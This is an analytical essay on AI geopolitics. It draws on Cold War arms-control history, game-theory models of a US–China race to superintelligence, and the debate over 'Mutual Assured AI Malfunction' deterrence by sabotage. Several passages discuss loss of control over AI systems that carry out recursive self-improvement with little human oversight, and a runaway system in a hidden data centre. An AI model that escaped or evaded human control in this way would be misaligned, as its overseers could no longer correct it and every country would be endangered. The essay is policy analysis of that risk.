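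The ABM Treaty also survived a violation. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one, and Soviet officials admitted the breach in 1989. Neither side left the treaty over it. The United States withdrew in 2002, when it wanted defences against smaller countries.

### Smallpox and secret weapons

The most successful joint project between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War was the eradication of smallpox. In 1958 the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed a worldwide campaign against the disease. The World Health Organization expanded it in 1967 under an American epidemiologist, Donald Henderson, and the Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. The last natural case occurred in 1977. Both countries wanted the disease gone, vaccinating people revealed no military secrets, and eradication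 gave neither country an advantage over the other.

In the same years, Soviet military scientists were growing the smallpox virus as a weapon. After signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government created a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people and hid much of the weapons work. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

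The Soviet Union could be trusted on some issues but not on others. Its doctors cooperated sincerely on smallpox while its weapons scientists violated the Biological Weapons Convention. Cheating offered a possible military advantage, and nobody had the right to inspect the laboratories. Soviet officials also seem to have believed that the Americans were cheating, a belief that inspections might have disproved.

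### How détente broke down

Hawks also have good evidence from the collapse of détente, the easing of tension that produced the treaties of the early 1970s. SALT did not cover medium-range missiles, and from 1976 the Soviet Union deployed the new SS-20, aimed largely at Western Europe. The Soviet Union also backed Cuban troops in Angola and Ethiopia, and in December 1979 it invaded Afghanistan. President Carter had signed SALT II that June, but in January 1980 he asked the Senate to put it aside. Palme recalled that when his commission first met that September, negotiations had stopped and little remained of the dialogue but accusations.

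The rivalry also continued in the nuclear arms race, not only in wars in other countries. In *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, Zubok describes Soviet leaders who negotiated because they understood the danger and cost of the arms race. From the early 1980s they also repeatedly declared that nobody could win a nuclear war. Yet they kept building weapons, implicitly aiming to match the American arsenal and surpass it if they could. A hawk could fairly conclude that talk of shared danger had not restrained them much.

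But the United States was also adding warheads, and the agreements mostly lasted. Both countries kept roughly to the SALT II limits until 1986, although the Senate never approved the treaty, and the hotline, the test ban and the ABM Treaty all continued. Cooperation on weapons did not spread to the rest of the relationship, as some had hoped, but Schelling and Halperin had never promised that it would. Palme proposed keeping arms talks separate from everything else, which is sensible but hard to do in a democracy, where news of an invasion can affect how senators vote on a treaty.

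### How common security reached Moscow

Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in March 1985 with little experience of foreign policy. *Ideas do not float freely* (Risse-Kappen, 1994) argues that some of his ideas about security came from Western Europe through personal contacts. Egon Bahr, a West German Social Democrat, had brought the idea of common security into the Palme Commission. Its Soviet member, Georgii Arbatov, who headed a Moscow institute that studied the United States, later advised Gorbachev. In February 1986 Gorbachev told a Communist Party congress that security between the two superpowers "can only be mutual", and he later called his views "close or identical" to those of Bahr and the Palme Commission.

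Gorbachev's own acknowledgement is decent evidence, though he was courting Western Europe and had reason to flatter his hosts. Holloway, in *Moving to Globalization*, adds that many people around the world already believed that security had to be mutual, and that the Moscow institutes gave Gorbachev no finished doctrine. Gorbachev also faced a stagnant economy, a fruitless war in Afghanistan and an arms race with a richer country. Zubok gives most weight to Gorbachev's plans for domestic reform, which required an end to the arms race, and to the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986.

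These explanations fit together reasonably well. Economic pressure explains why Gorbachev wanted to leave the arms race, but another leader could have responded differently. His adviser Georgi Shakhnazarov, whom Holloway quotes, thought someone from the old guard would have continued the race. Common security helps explain why Gorbachev was willing to accept unequal cuts.

Under the INF Treaty of December 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspectors visited bases, watched the destruction and were stationed outside one missile factory in each country. Soviet leaders had long refused foreigners such access. They first accepted on-site inspection in 1986, for conventional forces, at talks in Stockholm.

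According to Zubok, military leaders resisted both the inspections and the loss of the SS-20s, but Gorbachev overruled them. In May 1987 a young German, Mathias Rust, landed a small plane on Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to purge the high command. More than 150 officers lost their posts. Even so, he had not given up deterrence. After his 1986 summit with President Reagan in Reykjavik, he had assured the armed forces that the Soviet Union would keep its ability to retaliate and that their budget was safe.

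Hawks credit the treaty to pressure. NATO began deploying Pershing II missiles in Western Europe in 1983, and Zubok confirms that the Kremlin saw them as its most threatening problem. The final terms were also close to an American proposal from the early 1980s. The missiles were probably necessary, since Gorbachev would have had little to gain from a trade without them. But they were not enough, because the Soviets first responded to them by walking out of the talks.

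Gorbachev took common security more seriously than any other leader, and his country ceased to exist four years after the treaty. Its economy and national conflicts contributed far more to its collapse than missile cuts did. But Zubok thinks that Gorbachev's refusal to use force, at home or abroad, helps to explain why the Soviet Union disappeared so quickly and peacefully. His example won't encourage a government that cares above all about its own survival.

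### What the successes had in common

A vivid crisis seems to help enemies cooperate. The Cuban missile crisis came shortly before the hotline and the test ban, and Chernobyl shortly before the INF Treaty. But the Baruch Plan failed even though it followed Hiroshima, which was more vivid than either, and no single crisis prompted SALT or the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The evidence on rough parity is similarly mixed. The superpowers negotiated SALT when their arsenals were becoming comparable, as Palme's principle would suggest. But they agreed on a hotline and a test ban in 1963, when the United States had about six or seven times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. Mutual vulnerability may matter more than parity. By 1963, unlike in 1946, each country could do terrible damage to the other.

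Cold War arms limits seem to have worked better when both sides could check them. Negotiators banned the nuclear tests they could detect and froze the number of missile launchers, which they could count. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it on a huge scale. Checking did not prevent every violation, as the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk shows, but it let the other side find a violation before it became decisive.

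Each agreement also needed a leader who could win over or defeat the hawks on his own side. Kennedy bargained with his generals, Nixon's long anti-communist record protected him, and Gorbachev removed officers. SALT II lacked enough domestic support, and the Senate never ratified it.

Most of these agreements also required little sacrifice. When the two sides limited missile defences in 1972, few military planners expected such defences to work well, and a hotline costs almost nothing. The INF Treaty is the main case in which both governments destroyed modern weapons they had recently paid for, and by then the Soviet Union was already looking for a way out of the contest. The record therefore gives good reason to expect rivals to agree on warnings and on limits to things they barely want, but much less reason to expect them to give up something that might help them win.

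### Where the comparison with AI fails

Many of the works that Hatz reviewed point out that private companies, not governments, lead the development of AI. Kennedy could stop atmospheric tests by giving an order to people who worked for him. A president would have to restrain companies with investors, customers and lawyers to stop the training of an AI model. AI is also a product that people want, so a limit on it could deprive a country of medicines and economic growth as well as military power, whereas ending atmospheric tests took no useful product away from anyone.

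AI is also harder to observe than nuclear weapons. A missile silo stays in place and a nuclear explosion shakes the ground, but AI is software, and anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it. Governments might count the advanced chips used to train large models, and Baker, in a work included in Hatz's review, argues that checks on chips could make the problem manageable. But unlike uranium, chips give off no radiation to help inspectors find them.

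Sharing safety methods may be difficult too. Hatz describes research by Ding on American efforts to help the Soviet Union, Russia and China with nuclear safety. Simple methods were easier to share than complex ones, which required close technical work and a lot of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Methods for controlling an advanced AI system are likely to be complex, and some might also make the system more useful to a rival.

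Even parity may have different effects in a technology race than in the Cold War. Palme wanted equal forces because they made negotiation possible. But in a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, particular dangers arise when competitors are closely matched.

The biggest difference between nuclear weapons and AI is when the danger begins. A nuclear weapon in storage is fairly safe, so two enemies can keep thousands of them and concentrate on never using them. Nuclear deterrence depends on this, and proposals to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage have to adapt the idea. If the argument about loss of control is right, an AI system could become dangerous while its developers are still training or testing it. Equal limits like those in SALT would then not help much, because dividing uncontrollable systems equally between two countries would not make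 anyone safer.

Biological weapons are closer to AI in this respect, because they can escape from the people who make them. In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat and continued the programme. Seven years later it could not hide Chernobyl for long, because Swedish instruments picked up the fallout within two days. Gorbachev then used the disaster to argue for disarmament. An accident with an AI system inside a closed laboratory might be as easy to hide as the anthrax leak, at least at first.

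## When do the two threats recommend the same action, and when do they conflict?

A government that fears both China and losing control of AGI has to decide whether to race or hold back. It can get an answer from even a very small model in game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, but the answer depends on how much it fears each threat.

### A model with two states

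Suppose two states each decide, once and without seeing the other's decision, whether to race to superintelligence or to restrain themselves. If both restrain, nothing changes and each gets 0. If a state builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it, that state dominates the other and gets A, while the other gets −D. If the builder loses control, both states suffer a catastrophe and each gets −C.

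The chance of losing control is s if one state races alone and r if both race. Normally r is higher, because competitors cut corners. If both race, each is equally likely to finish first.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains | 0 | −(1 − s)D − sC |
| State races | (1 − s)A − sC | −rC |

The bottom right entry is simple because it assumes that A = D. Each state then wins half the time and loses the other half, so the gains and losses from dominance cancel and only the risk of catastrophe remains.

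Comparing the two rows gives a rule for each column:

- Against a restrained rival, racing is better if (1 − s)A − sC > 0, which means s < A/(A + C).
- Against a racing rival, racing is better if −rC > −(1 − s)D − sC, which means r < s + (1 − s)D/C.

A state's desire to dominate matters whether its rival shows restraint or races, but its fear of being dominated matters only if the rival races.

### The same fears in different sizes

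Let C = 100 and A = D = 10, so that catastrophe is ten times as bad as domination by the rival. These numbers are invented, and only their ratios matter. Racing against a restrained rival is then the better choice if s is below 10/110, or about 9%. The last row of the table keeps C at 100 but raises A and D to 50.

| A = D | s | r | Race alone | Rival races alone | Both race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
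| 10 | 5% | 10% | 4.5 | −14.5 | −10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10 | 12% | 18% | −3.2 | −20.8 | −18 | Assurance game |
| 10 | 15% | 30% | −6.5 | −23.5 | −30 | Restraint is best regardless |
| 50 | 12% | 18% | 32 | −56 | −18 | Prisoner's dilemma |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both held back. In an assurance game, each state prefers to hold back if it is sure the other will, and otherwise to race.

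If the risk of catastrophe is 15% when one state races and 30% when both do, a state should hold back even while its rival races. Joining in would avoid an expected loss of 8.5 from being dominated, but add an expected loss of 15 from the higher risk of catastrophe.

The last row has the same risks as the assurance game. Each government still expects an 18% chance of catastrophe if both race, and still thinks catastrophe is twice as bad as domination by its rival. But it now races whatever the other does. An official can therefore believe sincerely and consistently in both threats while following the same policy as someone who believes only in the threat from China, which makes the two people hard to tell apart from outside.

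In every row, both states prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, so fear of China and fear of losing control support the same agreement. The two fears conflict when there is no agreement, or when the other side might break it.

The trust needed in an assurance game also depends on the size of the prize. With risks of 12% and 18% and A = D = 10, a state should restrain itself if it thinks its rival is at least 47% likely to do the same. If A and D rise to 13, it needs to be at least 91% sure. Above about 13.6, no amount of confidence is enough, because the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Verification can increase a state's confidence in its rival, but it cannot by itself remove the state's own incentive to break a deal.

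Another combination of risks produces a game of chicken. If s is 5% and r is 20%, with A = D = 10, each state wants to race only if the other does not. A state gains by convincing its rival that it will race no matter what, since the rival's best reply is not to race. If both states try this, both race, which is the most dangerous outcome.

Some evidence suggests that people respond to how much they expect to gain from winning. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) reported on exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. But participants didn't face the consequences of their advice, and a president might be more careful.

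### Is it a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game?

The closest published model is in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organisation RAND. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Accelerating raises a country's chance of finishing first, but it also creates expected harm for both countries, from misuse and war as well as loss of control.

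Suppose acceleration raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 70%, and finishing first is worth 50 more than finishing second. The gain is 20% of 50, or 10. If the shared cost is below 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 10, they are in an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

In their model, a country always wants to accelerate if its rival does, however great the danger. This is because they assume the shared cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country adds no further danger by following its rival. They mention a possible extension in which a second racer does add to the risk.

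That alternative seems more realistic. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and Perry World House, Miles Brundage argues that competition already makes AI companies less careful. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed for weaker safeguards if competitors weakened theirs. Companies had sometimes held models back for many months before release, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers days or weeks to test them. Brundage accepts that some of that change came from better-organised testing. His examples are also about companies, and states might behave differently.

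In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from the race supporters' own premise that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. For a system to overcome every other army and every rival AI, its abilities would have to grow extremely fast, since slow growth would let other countries keep up. But fast growth would leave little time to develop methods of control, and losing control of a system that could defeat any army would be disastrous.

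If they are right, A and D cannot rise to 50 while the risks stay at 12% and 18%, because whatever makes the prize so large also makes it more dangerous. With A = D = 50, racing against a restrained rival is no longer worthwhile once s exceeds one third. Risks of 35% if one side races and 50% if both do would restore the assurance game. But Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely loss of control is, so they show that the risks rise with the prize, but not that they rise far enough to restore that game.

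Their conclusion also depends on the assumption that governments seek survival and not expansion, which puts A near zero in the two-state model. Such a state never gains by racing against a restrained rival, but it may still race out of fear. In one of their examples, the United States expects a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If American leaders consider Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction, they build. In the model, a state for which D equals C should race against a racing rival at any risk short of certain catastrophe.

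The dispute is partly about whether governments want to dominate or only fear being dominated. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration has announced that it aims for "global AI dominance". This aim may be partly a slogan, but Chinese planners can't safely assume so.

Anything that makes winning the race less valuable also makes restraint easier. If James Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence, even a country with an enormous technological lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Both A and D would then be smaller than supporters of a race believe.

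### The argument for a lead

Many people who worry about both threats want to race to gain a lead and then use it to be cautious later, rather than choose between racing and restraint. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, wrote of the ability to "cash in" parts of a lead.

The oldest formal model of the AI race, in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), gives the argument some support. In the model, several teams can move faster by taking fewer precautions. Each team's "enmity" towards the others measures how much it minds losing, from 0 if it doesn't care who wins to 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In the symbols used above, enmity equals (A + D)/(A + C), which is 0.18 when A = D = 10 and 0.67 when A = D = 50.

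If every team knows how far ahead the leader is, the leader's level of safety equals its lead divided by its enmity (how much it fears losing), up to a maximum of 1. A larger lead therefore makes the leader safer, but much less so when it is very afraid of losing. For example, suppose the lead is 0.1, or a tenth of the advantage a team could gain by abandoning all precautions. The leader avoids disaster 55% of the time if its enmity is 0.18, but only 15% of the time if its enmity is 0.67.

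A newer model, in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), allows one country to start ahead. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. If the countries are evenly matched and the winner takes everything, a country will pause while its rival races only if catastrophe is at least 8.9 times as bad as winning is good. For a frontrunner with an 88% chance of winning, the threshold is 1.4 times.

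If the frontrunner pauses, the country behind may keep racing, because doing so raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. That gain is worth the danger unless catastrophe is at least 3.6 times as bad as winning is good. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". It is still safer than a mutual race, because the overall risk of catastrophe falls from 15% to about 6%. This supports the case for having a lead, although the exact figures depend heavily on their assumptions. The pause they model is also unusually attractive because, unlike a lasting ban, it still lets one country get superintelligence safely afterwards.

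Fear of catastrophe can itself be a reason to race if the rival is much more careless. Suppose an American project would lose control of AGI 10% of the time and a Chinese project 20% of the time. If both race and each wins half the time, the average risk is 15%, which is lower than the 20% risk if only China builds AGI. But if competition makes both projects more careless and raises the average risk by more than five percentage points, racing becomes the more dangerous choice. Chinese officials can make the same argument with the countries reversed.

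### Would anyone spend the lead?

*Against Aschenbrenner* objected that a leader might never use its lead for safety. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader uses all of its lead for safety because the lead has no other use. A real government could keep its lead as insurance or use it to gain power over other countries. It would also always have a reason to put off being cautious. If AI becomes more dangerous as it improves, a month of caution will seem more valuable next year than now, and the same will be true next year.

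Aschenbrenner assumed that Washington would want to use its advantage to set up an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues doubt this, because the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would have the goals its makers intended. They add that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home.

The lead might also disappear before anyone could use it for safety work. Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, studied how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project. He concluded that even with security as strict as that at Los Alamos, ideas would leak and rival AI teams would stay close behind. He therefore rejects plans that leave safety work until just before the breakthrough.

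Katzke and Futerman go further. They argue that if China can steal American research, the United States has no lead, and if it can't, China may attack the project to stop the United States from gaining a decisive advantage. China would hold back if it thought it could still win, but then the race would be close and would leave no time for safety. This argument is probably too simple, since attacking a nuclear power is so dangerous that China might accept falling behind. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a rival's AI programme while the programme still looks harmless, though they think this could change if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way.

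Using a lead to do safety research might not reduce the danger either. Hatz, Stafford and colleagues found in their model of technology races that investing in safety can increase overall risk, because it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner.

A lead can still be useful to a cautious government. The models support the narrower claim that a leader who already wants to be cautious gives up less by being cautious when its lead is larger.

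### What the two-state model leaves out

Several companies and states may be able to build very advanced AI, and restraint between two countries does little if a third goes ahead. Armstrong and colleagues model teams racing to build AI. If the teams are bitter enemies who know nothing about their own or each other's progress, and cutting corners matters about as much as skill, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Adding teams usually raises the danger in the model, but not always when each team knows only its own ability.

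Nobody knows r or s, and honest experts give very different estimates. Suppose five governments estimate the risk of racing alone at 6%, 10%, 12%, 14% and 18%. With C = 100 and A = 10, only the government with the 6% estimate wants to race while the others restrain, but that is enough to endanger all five. Rendall and colleagues warn of this problem, called the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious actor decides the outcome for everyone. Two governments may also disagree about which game they are playing. If American leaders see an assurance game and Chinese leaders see a prisoner's dilemma, or the reverse, trust alone won't produce restraint.

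More information about rivals' progress would not necessarily make the race safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of two enemy teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the teams learn how far each has got, because close rivals cut more corners when they know they are close. Sarah Kreps argues almost the opposite in her paper for the RAND and Perry World House collection. She thinks the most dangerous time is a long, uncertain period before AGI arrives, when states may misread each other's abilities and intentions, so a faster and more transparent race could be safer. She is mainly concerned with war by miscalculation, while Armstrong and colleagues study accidents caused by haste. Openness could make war less likely but loss of control more likely, and its net effect would then depend on which danger is larger.

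Countries decide repeatedly whether to cooperate, and they can punish each other for cheating. Abraham and colleagues find that repetition can sustain cooperation even where a single decision would produce a prisoner's dilemma. It works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and slower development brings large benefits in the meantime. Short timelines weaken this effect, because a country that expects the contest to end next year has little to fear from punishment the year after. The people most worried about both threats tend to expect AGI soon, so they have the least reason to rely on this effect.

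States have options besides racing and restraint, including sabotage. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a contest in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other.

**Internal politics.** People within a country have different payoffs. Roussel and colleagues note that an American administration also competes in elections every few years, which may favour decisions that are bad for the country in the long run. A president who pauses could lose office for falling behind China long before anyone knew whether the pause had prevented a disaster. Leaders may also have more to gain than citizens. Katzke and Futerman argue that the few people in control of a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country. If those people make the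 decision, A is their own gain, while the whole population would suffer in a catastrophe.

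## How does deterrence by sabotage join the two threats?

A state whose rival is racing to superintelligence can join the race, hold back, or try to wreck the rival's project. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. Their strategy is built around a deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which states threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance.

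### How the threat is supposed to work

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restated the argument six months later in a reply to critics. It runs roughly like this:

1. A state hands AI research over to AI systems, which design their own successors with little human oversight. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this an "intelligence recursion".
2. If the state keeps control of the result, it may gain weapons that no rival can resist, and perhaps a way to defeat nuclear deterrence.
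3. If it loses control, the system threatens every country, including the state's allies.
4. Rivals are in danger in both cases, and they can't rely on a promise that the state will use its power peacefully. They therefore have reason to stop the project early.
5. They also have the means, because advanced AI depends on huge data centres, laboratories with weak security and a fragile supply of chips.
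6. A state that expects rivals to wreck its project has less reason to begin.

Fear of domination and fear of catastrophe add together as reasons to stop a rival. In the two-state model with D = 10 and C = 100, a restrained state's expected loss from a racing rival comes mostly from domination if the risk of losing control is 5%, and mostly from catastrophe if it is 15%. Two officials could therefore disagree about which danger is greater and still both want to stop the rival.

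A state would begin with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on AI infrastructure and finally hostilities that extend beyond AI. Starting with covert sabotage gives the rival a chance to back down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper by two of Rendall's co-authors, notes that the proposal treats physical attacks as a last resort.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also suggested ways to keep these threats from starting a war by accident. Rivals would tell each other which projects they consider intolerable and how they might respond. They would build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and would avoid hardening them in ways that look like preparation for a bid for dominance. Inspections would help each side tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs consumer services.

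Deterrence is one of the strategy's three pillars, alongside nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means keeping advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other reckless users. Competitiveness means keeping the United States strong in AI, for instance by making AI chips at home so that a war over Taiwan could not cut off the supply. Michael Mazarr, a RAND political scientist and one of MAIM's main critics, describes this pillar as ensuring that others don't reach superintelligence first (Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*).

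| Pillar | What it offers someone who fears a rival | What it offers someone who fears for humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Stops a rival from dominating | Stops a rival from losing control |
| Nonproliferation | Keeps chips and models from hostile states | Keeps them from terrorists |
| Competitiveness | Keeps the United States from falling behind | Very little |

TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which presents the proposal to a general audience, relies mostly on the fear of domination. It says that the United States might threaten cyberattacks to keep China from getting superintelligence, and that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would respond similarly if the United States were close to a monopoly on power.

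### Can rivals see enough to act?

A state can only stop a bid for dominance that it notices. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that the United States or China would notice in time or read the signs correctly. Intelligence agencies can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from new algorithms, which are much harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than leading American ones. A breakthrough might also come too quickly for a rival to confirm it, and China would have to watch at least a dozen American laboratories that work on frontier models. Successful spying also creates a risk of theft, because an agent who can see how close a rival is to superintelligence can probably steal what the rival has learned.

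The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and attack. It might also miss a new design until it was too late. Arnold thinks the fear of being too late could start a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but they attribute this to the race rather than their proposal. They argue that states would spy on each other and fear sudden breakthroughs even without a written deterrence doctrine, and that inspections and agreed warnings should improve states' guesses. They also cite projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond.

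This answers only part of the objection. A government that has promised to respond with sabotage must decide whether a worrying report triggers that promise, when it could otherwise just collect more information. Inspections may not settle the question. Rendall and colleagues point out that assessments of AI systems' abilities are imprecise and often wrong, so even an inspector with full access to a model might not be able to tell how dangerous it was.

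### Does the nuclear comparison hold?

MAIM takes its name from MAD, the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven features that made MAD work. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it. The victim's own weapons would survive and very probably reach their targets. Nuclear weapons don't escape their owners, and both sides understand all of this. Wildeford and Delaney think MAIM lacks some of these features and may lack the rest.

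Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Deterrence worked in the Cold War because neither side could strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be ready to strike first. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, had already warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also doubted that either country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

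*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula to show how a nuclear standoff differs from an AGI race. Let p be the chance that a nuclear first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, W the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the resources used to mount the strike. Striking is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than (I + (1 − p)W)/p. With I = 1 and W = 100, the prize must exceed 102 if p is 50%, and 910 if p is 10%. When both sides' weapons are secure, p is low and each side can wait, but a state in an AGI race can't, because it has no means of retaliating if it finishes second and shares in the catastrophe if the winner loses control.

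That result weakens the hope that nuclear deterrence will carry over to AI unchanged, but it also explains why MAIM calls for sabotage before a project is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja say their critics apply the wrong standard, because MAIM is a form of preemption and resembles American action against Iran's nuclear programme more than MAD. They argue that the saboteur doesn't need weapons that survive a first strike, and the victim doesn't need to know who the saboteur was, because the expected loss of the project is the deterrent. Hendrycks and Khoja also reject RAND's charge that the threat is coercive, since they see the state that seeks total dominance as the aggressor and sabotage as self-defence.

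The Iranian comparison is more accurate than the one with MAD, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States and China both have them, and those weapons might deter the sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar American warnings as evidence that a vague threat can work, since nobody has taken down the US power grid with a cyberattack. But if vague nuclear threats deter attacks on the power grid, they may also deter attacks on data centres.

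### Where would the line be?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) favours halting the development of superintelligence, so it does not object to MAIM's aim. But in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis finds that the proposal falls short of most of his seven conditions for successful deterrence. It must be impossible to do the forbidden thing without crossing the red line, and both sides must understand where that line is. The state making the threat must be able to monitor the line, and must be both able and willing to carry out the threat. The threatened harm must outweigh the gain from crossing the line, and the state being deterred must take such harm into account.

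Hendrycks suggests fully automated AI research as the red line. But AI takes over research gradually, so a state could approach the line in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of self-improvement may already be visible, given how much AI coding agents now contribute to building AI. If so, AI companies could cross the line in the course of their ordinary work.

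Abecassis also finds the argument circular. States are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but they need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation on its own would be a clear enough case, and that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. Courts, for example, enforce laws that contain vague words like "reasonable". Governments could clarify their limits in regular talks, and if talks failed, a government could use a small act of sabotage to signal that the other side had gone too far.

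Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* offers an example in support of vague red lines. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but the uncertainty still makes Russia more careful. However, a pilot can see the border, while AI developers often cannot predict what their next model will be able to do, so a company might cross a vague line without meaning to.

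Abecassis would move the line much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or the gathering of large numbers of them in data centres. Both are easier to watch than research. But countries would give up some of the benefits of advanced AI, and this version of deterrence would come close to a ban on building it.

### Would the threat stop anyone?

Even a clear and visible red line is little use if a state still gains by crossing it. Rehman and his co-authors argued that a state whose programme is sabotaged loses no more than if it had stopped the programme out of fear, so it might as well try.

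Adding sabotage to the two-state model shows when the threat of it would deter a state from racing. Suppose racing alone is worth 4.5 to a state, as in the earlier example with a 5% risk, and having its project wrecked is worth −1. Sabotage must then succeed more than 82% of the time to make racing a bad bet. If racing alone is worth 32, as in the example with the larger prize, sabotage must succeed more than 97% of the time. If a state whose project is wrecked loses only the prize, no success rate below 100% will deter it.

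Abecassis doubts that sabotage could come close to such rates. Developers can restore an earlier version of a damaged model and replace or move hardware. In the tabletop exercises he describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both but never stopped either. He concludes that deterring a determined state would probably require threatening things other than AI, which makes a wider war more likely.

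Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be worthwhile even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. A state that expects sabotage has to spend money on protection, which slows its research, and it may choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it ignores every warning, its rivals at least learn what it intends. They add that few states would race against such opposition regardless of the consequences. The claim that MAIM would still be worthwhile is plausible, but it describes hindering a race more than deterring one, and a state that has hidden and fortified its project would be harder to inspect.

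Delaney estimates how likely the whole argument is to hold, assuming the United States is in the lead. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The combined chance is about 25%. These are one researcher's guesses, but a 25% chance of a serious delay is much lower than the word "assured" suggests.

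### Protecting AI projects instead of threatening them

Some of MAIM's critics at RAND have since proposed the opposite approach. Under Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also gather better intelligence on AI, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare society for attacks and accidents. It would hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure, which Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to leave exposed. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience, and say their plan is meant neither to win the race nor to slow it.

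Mazarr's case depends on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment offers total dominance. A first strike would then gain little. But if he is wrong and recursive self-improvement runs out of control in a hardened, hidden data centre, nobody outside will have an easy way to stop it.

He also reports that neither government seems to think in MAIM's terms yet. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, and most accounts of Chinese thinking describe a long competition over the use of AI, with no decisive moment approaching. MAIM could hardly deter governments with these assumptions, because neither expects the other to attack.

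### Is fear of domination enough?

China could threaten American AI projects without believing that humans might lose control of AI. Delaney treats American domination and an uncontrolled American AI as two ways China could lose its power, and either would give it a reason to act. If each country can stop the other from building superintelligence, fear of domination could keep both from building it, whatever their leaders think about safety.

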